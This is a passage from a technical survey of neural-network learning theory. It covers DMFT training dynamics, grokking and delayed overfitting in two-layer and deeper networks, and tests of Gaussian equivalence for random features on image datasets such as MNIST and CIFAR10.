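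The thresholds rise during training. When $\alpha$ is between $4.35$ and $6.05$, the Hessian of the GeLU unit contains information about the true direction at the random start and then loses it. The early steps fit noise, which seems to make the useful direction harder to find.

Both thresholds are also far above $\alpha=0.5$, where a spectral method already works. This method computes the leading eigenvector of a matrix like $H$, with well-chosen weights in place of the $G_\mu$. Gradient descent in effect runs a spectral method too, but with whatever weights the loss, the activation and the early training produce. Starting the GeLU unit from the best spectral estimate instead of at random reduced the number of examples it needed by a factor of about five.

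Above the threshold, the test loss improves long after the training loss does, a pattern called grokking. In a run with $d=5000$ and $\alpha=17.5$, the training loss fell early, but the test loss stayed near its initial value until about step 80, when the weights turned towards the true direction. In a second set of runs with a smaller learning rate, the weights turned after about 100 steps at $\alpha=15$ and about 300 at $\alpha=10$, but never turned at $\alpha=5$. At $\alpha=50$, learning was fast and the gap between the two losses was negligible. The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue is barely separated from the bulk there.

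Finding the direction doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In the run at $\alpha=17.5$, both losses levelled off at around 0.6. A single GeLU unit is nearly zero for negative preactivations, so it cannot represent $z^2$ even if its weights align perfectly with the direction.

### Learning first and overfitting later

In the two-cluster example, training from zero starts to overfit right after the first step, but in large two-layer networks overfitting can start much later. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyzes gradient flow on both layers with squared loss and noisy labels that depend on one hidden direction with information exponent 1. It first takes $n$ and $d$ to infinity, then the number of hidden units $p$, keeping the number of examples per hidden weight, $n/(pd)$, fixed.

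DMFT for such a network normally requires sampling the process for a typical example. To avoid this, they replace each example's error $y-f(x)$, viewed as a random function of all the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. The correlation and response functions then obey simpler equations, whose large-$p$ limit they can analyse. When the output weights start small, training has three stages:

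| Training time | Training and test error | Average size of the output weights $a_j$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| order 1 | fall together | order 1 |
| between 1 and $p$ | training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant, small gap | between 1 and $\sqrt p$ |
| order $p$ and beyond | training error goes to zero, test error rises | order $\sqrt p$ |

The network learns the hidden direction in the first stage but fits little of the noise until the third. By the end of the third stage, it has lost the direction, and its test error approaches that of a kernel method, which combines features fixed before training.

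A standard bound explains the $\sqrt p$ in the last column. If the output weights have average size $A$, the gap between training and test error is at most of order $A\sqrt{d/n}$. With 0.3 examples per hidden weight, as in the main illustration, $n/d=0.3p$ and the bound becomes $A/\sqrt{0.3p}$, so the network cannot fit order-one noise until $A$ reaches the order of $\sqrt p$. Gradient flow that starts with small output weights needs a time of order $p$ to reach that size. In these units of time, a network ten times as wide, trained on ten times as many examples, starts to overfit about ten times later, which leaves a wide window for early stopping.

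Large initial output weights, of order $\sqrt p$, remove this protection because they make the network flexible enough to fit noise from the start of training.

Three kinds of evidence support this picture. The DMFT equations become exact for the Gaussian version as $n$ and $d$ grow, and the curves for the three stages are numerical solutions of these equations. Montanari and Urbani report that the same equations describe the training of actual networks well. They also prove two simpler results without the Gaussian replacement, including a lower bound on the time at which overfitting can begin. Taking $p$ to infinity last still restricts the picture to networks whose width is much smaller than their input dimension.

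### More than one hidden layer

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) describes, with proof, each step of full-batch gradient descent for networks of any fixed depth and width. The task is regression with squared loss, and each label is a function of one projection of the input, plus noise. The input entries must be independent and have light tails, but they don't have to be Gaussian.

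The first layer behaves like the single-layer model, with random weights and memory terms. The later layers contain a fixed number of weights, and the gradient for each is an average over all $n$ examples, so by the law of large numbers these weights follow a deterministic path.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the later layers' weights depend on all the examples at once, so gradient descent on the whole network does not fit the form that the reduction to AMP requires. Han and Imaizumi therefore work one step at a time. Once they know the limits of the later layers up to step $t$, they substitute those limits, apply the AMP-type theory to the first layer, and use the result to find the limits at the next step.

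The theorem gives the training and test error at every step as low-dimensional Gaussian averages. As in the single-layer model, the two errors differ only because of the memory terms. Han and Imaizumi use this difference to build an algorithm that runs alongside gradient descent and estimates the current test error using only the training data, not the true direction or the label function.

They also imply that, at any depth, such a network's output on a new input is approximately a function of a few projections of the input plus Gaussian noise. Each projection direction combines the true direction with the starting weights, and the noise comes from having only a fixed number of examples per dimension.

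Han and Imaizumi argue that assuming a finite width matches practice better than assuming an infinite one. They cite the image classifier ResNet-152, which has layers up to 2,048 units wide and inputs of about 150,000 dimensions. The comparison is fair, but the theory is still hard to use at that size. With 2,048 units, $C(t,t')$ has about four million entries for each pair of training times, and the theorem doesn't cover widths that grow with $d$.

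Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, models depth with a differential equation that transforms the input continuously, instead of a stack of layers. DMFT then has to describe two kinds of time, one for the passage of an input through the network and one for training. The resulting equations agree with simulations, but they cover only one-pass training on data from a teacher of the same form, where overfitting does not arise. Urbani calls training deeper networks on complex data an open challenge.

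### Very wide networks

Much of the literature on neural networks uses "DMFT" for a different limit, in which the width goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed. Huang and Deng review the version that Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan published in 2022. In this limit, the randomness of the initial weights averages out, so two networks with enough hidden units follow the same path when trained on the same data, even if they start from different random weights.

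The equations describe a typical hidden unit, again driven by Gaussian noise and a delayed response, but the order parameters are kernels over pairs of training examples. One kernel is the average, over all units, of the product of a unit's activation on example $\mu$ at time $t$ and its activation on example $\nu$ at time $t'$. For 2,000 examples, this kernel has four million entries per pair of times, compared with nine in the matrix $C$ of a network with three hidden units.

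The scaling of the output determines whether such a network learns features. If the sum over $N$ units is divided by $\sqrt N$, each unit's weights stay close to their initial values, the kernels stay constant, and training amounts to kernel regression. Dividing by $N$, with a matching learning rate, lets the weights move enough to change the kernels during training.

This theory can predict the output on a new input by adding that input to the list of examples without training on it. Averaging the error over many new inputs gives the test error for one training set. This doesn't give the test error as a function of $\alpha$, because the limit doesn't average over the data. To get that curve, we would have to assume a data model and solve the equations again for each sample size, or find another limit in which the data average out as well.

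Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activation, allow both averages at once. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive their training and test loss when the number of examples, the input dimension and the width are all comparable. Unlike in linear regression, the response functions depend on both times separately, because the layers change each other's effective learning rates as they train.

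### Regression, classification and open problems

The table compares the limits by what they predict about test error.

| Result | What grows | Prediction for test error | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMFT with a fixed number of hidden units | $n$ and $d$ | its value at any fixed time | regression, and classification with smooth losses |
| Montanari and Wang | $n$ and $d$, then time | whether training can later find the hard directions that would lower it | regression |
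| Montanari and Urbani | $n$ and $d$, then width | its course over three time scales | regression with squared loss |
| Han and Imaizumi | $n$ and $d$ | its value at any fixed step, and an estimate from training data | regression with squared loss |
| Wide-network DMFT | width | its value for a given training set | either |

Most of the recent theorems in this table are about regression, where test error is an average loss rather than the fraction of wrong labels. They do not carry over directly to classifiers. Montanari and Wang require the label to vary continuously with the hidden projections, which excludes labels given by the sign of a teacher's output. They also require the loss to vanish when the output equals the label, which excludes the logistic loss. Gaussian clusters fit the equations for a fixed number of hidden units more easily, because each label is chosen before its input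 rather than computed from it with a sharp threshold.

Huang and Deng write in their review that there is no quantitative theory of the transition between nearly fixed and changing features in networks of realistic width. For two-layer networks trained with added noise, however, theorems bound the error of the infinite-width description, which shrinks in proportion to one over the width. Huang and Deng still see a need for predictive theories of SGD, whose noise depends on the weights and the data.

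Researchers have begun to study attention and transformer training, but Huang and Deng find no unified treatment that covers the depth and scale of current models. They also want the theory to rely less on unstructured synthetic inputs and to include the correlations, latent geometry and non-Gaussian features of real data.

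## Random features and real data

The Gaussian formulas predict some errors on images correctly, even though images have bounded pixel values and strongly correlated neighbouring pixels, unlike the Gaussian inputs of the earlier sections. The prediction of a linear classifier depends on an input $x$ only through the output $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, a weighted sum over hundreds of coordinates, which can be close to Gaussian even when the coordinates are not. If the outputs within each class are Gaussian, the test error depends only on the means and covariances of the inputs.

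A central limit theorem of this kind holds only if the weights don't single out directions in which the inputs are far from Gaussian. Training could single out such directions because it chooses the weights from the data. Random features are the simplest non-Gaussian case in which mathematicians have settled whether it does.

### Features with a linear part and a noise part

In the random features model, standard normal inputs $x$ pass through $p$ hidden units with fixed random weights. Feature $j$ is $a_j=\sigma(f_j\cdot x)$, where $f_j$ is a random vector of length close to 1. Training fits a linear classifier with output $w\cdot a/\sqrt p$ to these features, so the model is a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

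Each $f_j\cdot x$ is close to a standard normal variable $s$, so we can split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with both:

$$\sigma(s)=\kappa_0+\kappa_1 s+\text{remainder},\qquad \kappa_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(s)],\quad \kappa_1=\mathbb E[s\,\sigma(s)],\quad \kappa_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(s)^2]-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2 ,$$

where $\kappa_2^2$ is the variance of the remainder. For the error function, $\sigma=\mathrm{erf}$, all three coefficients have closed forms. The function is odd, so $\kappa_0=0$. Integration by parts gives $\kappa_1=\mathbb E[\sigma'(s)]=2/\sqrt{3\pi}\approx0.651$, and the mean square is $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin\tfrac23\approx0.465$. That leaves $\kappa_2^2\approx0.465-0.424=0.040$, or $\kappa_2\approx0.20$. About 91% of each feature's variance is therefore linear in the input. For ReLU the coefficients are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, and the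 linear share is 73%.

Gaussian equivalence replaces the remainder by independent noise. The new features,

$$b_j=\kappa_0+\kappa_1\,f_j\cdot x+\kappa_2 z_j ,$$

with independent standard normal $z_j$, are Gaussian and have the same means and, in the limit, the same covariances as the original ones.

The remainder is a deterministic function of $x$, so treating it as noise needs justification. Two random vectors $f_i$ and $f_j$ have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. The covariance between the linear parts of two features is proportional to this overlap, but for erf features the covariance between the remainders is only on the order of the overlap cubed, about 0.00003 in 1,000 dimensions. If $p$ grows in proportion to $d$, such small covariances do not affect the classifier.

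Under this replacement, the output is a linear function of $x$ plus independent noise, so the classifier can't use any nonlinear structure in the labels. Random features are worse than the raw inputs even when a linear teacher provides the labels. With ten erf features per input dimension and unlimited examples, the best weights still have a test error of about 3%, while the test error of a linear classifier trained on $x$ approaches zero.

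### From a central limit theorem to trained weights

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a central limit theorem for such features: the outputs of student and teacher are jointly Gaussian in the limit if the weights are independent of the features and no weight is too large. Trained weights depend on the training features, so they do not meet the first condition. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, extended the result to trained weights.

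Their proof replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and bounds the change in the minimum of the training objective. Weights fitted without that example are independent of it, so a central limit theorem applies. After all $n$ swaps, the total change in the objective per feature still vanishes. For the test error, the proof adds to the objective small multiples of the output's variance and its covariance with the teacher's output. The rate at which the minimum changes with each multiplier gives the value of the corresponding quantity.

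The theorem requires standard normal inputs, Gaussian random vectors $f_j$, an odd and smooth activation, a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. These conditions cover logistic loss with erf features and a ridge penalty, but not the hinge loss or ReLU features. Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for ReLU too. They simulated logistic regression on tanh features with a sign teacher, 200 input dimensions and 600 examples. Averaged over 100 trials, the errors with nonlinear features and with Gaussian features were already very close to each other and to the theoretical curve.

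Montanari and Saeed later allowed some non-convex losses and more general features, provided that the outputs are Gaussian for every direction the trained weights might take. With two co-authors, they then extended the result to maximum-margin classifiers. For ridge regression, equivalence also holds when $n$ and $p$ grow like other powers of $d$.

### Tests on images

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) conjectured that features of real images also give the same errors as Gaussian vectors with matching covariances. Their theorem, which holds for convex losses and penalties, allows the teacher and student to receive different but correlated Gaussian vectors, so one can insert covariances measured on a data set.

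They tested it first with ridge regression on MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The labels were +1 for odd digits and −1 for even digits. The features were raw pixels, 1,953 random erf features, or 1,953 outputs of the scattering transform, a fixed image transform. The predicted mean squared error closely matched the measured one, including at the interpolation peak.

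On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, they used 2,352 features from a neural network trained on the whole data set. The agreement was just as good at several stages of the network's training. As training went on, the features concentrated in fewer directions, with only 380 independent ones left after 200 passes over the data.

The predictions failed when error was measured by counting wrong labels instead of by squared error. In one test, Loureiro and colleagues used the ridge regression weights unchanged and only took the sign of the output. The predictions also failed for logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR10 photographs labelled as animals or not.

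The theory for logistic regression did match the results on artificial images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns Gaussian noise into realistic-looking pictures. But another network labelled these images, so both the images and the labels differed from the real data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the real photographs or their labels caused the failure.

Modelling each class with its own Gaussian works better. Loureiro and colleagues applied their theorem for Gaussian clusters to logistic regression on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the mean and covariance of each class measured from the data. They report that the predicted test error and training loss agree well with experiment, both on raw pixels and on erf features. The best ridge penalty was finite, whereas for two balanced round clusters with the same noise variance, a larger penalty is always better.

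| Data | Training loss | Gaussian model | Quantity predicted | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, odd or even | squared | one for all images | mean squared error | close |
| MNIST, odd or even | squared | one for all images | fraction of wrong labels | poor |
| Fashion-MNIST, above or below the waist | squared | one for all images | mean squared error | close |
| CIFAR10, animal or not | logistic | one for all images | fraction of wrong labels | poor |
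| GAN images | logistic | one for all images | fraction of wrong labels | close |
| MNIST, odd or even | logistic | one per class | fraction of wrong labels | good |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothes or accessories | logistic | one per class | fraction of wrong labels | good |

The agreement is a judgement from plotted curves in every row, so small systematic errors could have escaped notice.

### A forecast or a fit?

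For ridge regression, the theory needs the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance of each feature with the label, and the variance of the label. With 1,953 features, these amount to about 1.9 million numbers. The per-class model for MNIST pixels needs about 617,000. Loureiro and colleagues show that every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels leads to the same prediction, so one doesn't have to find a hidden teacher.

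None of these numbers is tuned to match the error curves. But in the ridge experiments, the covariances come from the entire labelled data set, including the test images. Anyone with 70,000 labelled images can measure the error directly by training on some and testing on the rest. The experiments therefore test whether means and covariances determine the error, not whether the theory can forecast it from a small sample.

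A forecast would have to estimate the covariances from few images and predict the error for many more. Covariance estimates are poor unless the number of images is much larger than the number of features. For example, if 784 features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the true eigenvalues are all 1, but the eigenvalues estimated from 70,000 examples range from about 0.80 to 1.22, and those estimated from 2,000 examples range from about 0.14 to 2.64. In an experiment on MNIST, theory matched measurement less closely when the covariances were estimated from fewer images.

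A related problem appears when the training set approaches the size of the whole data set. When a kernel method is trained to tell eights from nines, with 7,000 images in total, the theory predicts that the error falls to zero, but the measured error levels off. The theory predicts zero error because it assumes a linear teacher that the student can recover exactly. The GAN experiments avoid both problems because a GAN can generate as many images as needed. The covariances in those experiments came from a million fresh samples.

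### Why squared error survives and classification error doesn't

The running example, with $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$, reproduces the pattern in the first two rows of the table. We replace the two clusters with one Gaussian cloud that has the same overall mean and covariance. We also replace the label with a Gaussian variable of variance 1 that has the same covariance with the input as the true label, and then train by least squares.

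The weights have $m=0.667$ and $C=1.11$ in both models. The output has variance $m^2+\Delta C=1$ and covariance $m$ with the label, so the mean squared error is

$$1-2m+m^2+\Delta C=0.667$$

in both. It contains nothing but second moments. The fraction of wrong signs depends on the whole joint distribution:

$$\text{two clusters: } Q\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\Delta C}}\right)\approx0.186,\qquad \text{one cloud: } \frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+\Delta C}}\right)\approx0.268 .$$

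The single cloud puts many inputs near the decision boundary, where the real data have a gap between two clusters. The discrepancy is even larger for the averaging classifier, 0.213 instead of 0.103.

Pesce and colleagues found in 2023 that modelling a mixture as a single Gaussian generally fails to predict the errors if the teacher's direction is correlated with the cluster centres or if the clusters have different covariances. With squared loss and a vanishing penalty, the single Gaussian still gave the correct training error when there were more examples than weights.

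### The condition for a Gaussian output

Using one Gaussian per class repairs the calculation above, but classes can have non-Gaussian structure of their own. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a condition for when this matters. Let $\bar w$ be the trained weight vector averaged over all possible training sets. For a fresh input,

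$$\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\;\approx\;\frac{\bar w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\text{independent Gaussian noise}.$$

The noise comes from the deviation of $w$ from its average $\bar w$. This deviation is random and points in no particular direction, so the output is Gaussian exactly when $\bar w\cdot x$ is Gaussian. The derivation assumes that the trained weights are asymptotically Gaussian. The equations for $\bar w$ and the noise level also rest on a conjectured but unproved extension of Gaussian comparison to non-Gaussian inputs.

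The Gaussian prediction can be correct even when the output is non-Gaussian. For ridge regression with a linear teacher, Yaakoubi and colleagues derive a squared test error that depends only on means and covariances. In their example, with 50 examples in 30 dimensions and entries drawn from two-peaked distributions, assuming Gaussian inputs gives the right error for squared loss, although the outputs are visibly non-Gaussian. When they mix some absolute loss into the training objective, the Gaussian prediction fails.

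For classifiers, a small change to the two clusters shows the effect. Let $v$ point along the first input coordinate, so that the label affects only that coordinate, and let every noise entry be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean and covariance of each cluster stay the same. The first coordinate of an example, multiplied by its label, is now either $1+0.71$ or $1-0.71$. Both are positive, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no errors, whereas with Gaussian noise it misclassifies 7.9% of examples.

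The averaging classifier has a test margin of $1\pm0.71$, plus noise from all the other coordinates. That noise is still Gaussian, with variance $\Delta^2/\alpha$, by the central limit theorem. Its test error is then easy to compute:

| Sample ratio $\alpha$ | Gaussian noise | Two-valued noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.016 |
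| infinite | 0.079 | 0 |

The Gaussian formula is too optimistic for small training sets and far too pessimistic for large ones. It is accurate around $\alpha=2$ only by coincidence, so a test at that sample ratio alone would have seemed to confirm it. If $v$ were spread evenly over all coordinates, the noise along $v$ would be a sum of many small terms and the formula would hold. Labels that depend on a few non-Gaussian coordinates therefore make the formula unreliable, even when all the noise entries are independent.

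In a similar model, Mai and Liao found in 2025 that training with squared loss on the real distribution gives practically the same classifier as training on the matching Gaussian mixture, but the test error on the real distribution is different. The averaging classifier in the table behaves the same way, with weights that follow the same distribution in both columns.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also tested MNIST pixels, with threes and sixes in one class and fours and sevens in the other. The outputs were clearly non-Gaussian. Neither predictions that assumed Gaussian outputs nor training on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances reproduced the measured performance. Their corrected formula followed the measurements, but it takes the distribution of $\bar w\cdot x$ as an input, which requires knowing more about the data than its means and covariances.

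This seems to conflict with the good per-class results for odd and even digits. The number of digits in each class might explain the difference. With two digits per class, the output can have two separate peaks, but with five, the peaks may blur into something closer to a single bell curve. Testing the same images with different groupings of digits would show whether this is right.

### Heavy tails

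Some inputs give non-Gaussian outputs even though they have no single bad direction. Suppose each example has its own random factor that multiplies every coordinate of its noise, much as contrast varies between photographs. Summing over the coordinates can't average out this factor, because they all share it.

If the noise along every direction follows a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 0.5, the best possible direction has a test error of 0.046, while the Gaussian prediction is 0.079. At variance 0.1, the test error is 0.006 and the Gaussian prediction is 0.0008. Heavy-tailed noise is usually smaller than Gaussian noise of the same variance but occasionally much larger, so the Gaussian prediction can be too high or too low.

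Yaakoubi and colleagues' condition doesn't apply here, because they assume that quantities such as the length of an input hardly vary between examples. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the outputs differed from the Gaussian prediction mainly in the tails. A shared factor of this kind could explain this, but so could other causes.

### Quadratic numbers of features

Gaussian equivalence can also fail for random features of Gaussian inputs, if there are enough features. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where $n$ and $p$ grow like $d^2$. The classifier can then learn quadratic functions of the input, and the quadratic part of each feature no longer acts as independent noise.

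When the features are all products $x_ix_j$, with a constant subtracted from the squares, equivalence depends on the target. If the target is the quadratic function $(s^2-1)/\sqrt2$ of a single projection $s=u\cdot x$, where $u$ has length 1, a well-trained model outputs nearly the same function. This function has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but it is positive only when $|s|>1$, which happens 32% of the time instead of 50%, so equivalence fails. If the target is instead a random combination of all the products, no single projection dominates, the output is close to Gaussian, and equivalence holds.

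Wen and colleagues simulated 1,250 examples in 50 dimensions with ReLU features. When the labels depended on one projection, Gaussian equivalence predicted the error correctly if the training and test losses were both quadratic, but not if either was a classification loss.

Their remedy keeps the few projections that determine the label, along with their squares, and replaces only the rest of the features with Gaussians. They prove that this gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of losses. Unlike the purely Gaussian version, it also predicts that the classifier can separate the classes with two parallel planes, one on each side of the origin. The remedy is harder to use on image data because one must first find the relevant projections.

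### The final classifier and the path to it

All the results in this section so far concern fully trained weights. The experiments with features from different stages of a network's training also froze those features and then fully trained the last layer, so they show how the final error depends on the features but don't test predictions for the course of training.

The earlier theorems on the course of training allow non-Gaussian inputs only if the entries are independent, as Nishiyama and Imaizumi assume. That excludes random features, because all the features of an example are functions of the same $x$, and images, because their pixels are correlated. The theorems also don't cover the two-valued example above, where $v$ has a single nonzero entry, because they require the signal to be spread over many coordinates. The first gradient step from zero gives the averaging classifier, so the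 table for that example already shows the Gaussian prediction failing after one step.

One could still predict the training path by inserting the covariance of random features into the DMFT equations for correlated Gaussian inputs, but Hu and Lu's theorem doesn't justify the prediction. The theorem compares the minima of two training objectives, and training can follow different paths on two objectives with the same minimum. A proof for the path would have to show that an example's outputs at several training times are jointly Gaussian, apart from the effect on them of the example's own earlier weight updates.

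Squared loss is the most promising case. Under gradient flow from zero, the weights at any time are a function of the sample covariance of the features and their sample covariance with the labels. The same two covariances determine the ridge solution, and random matrix theory gives the same limits for them under many distributions. If the mean squared error is predictable for ridge regression at every penalty, it should therefore also be predictable throughout training. The weights have no such formula under logistic loss.
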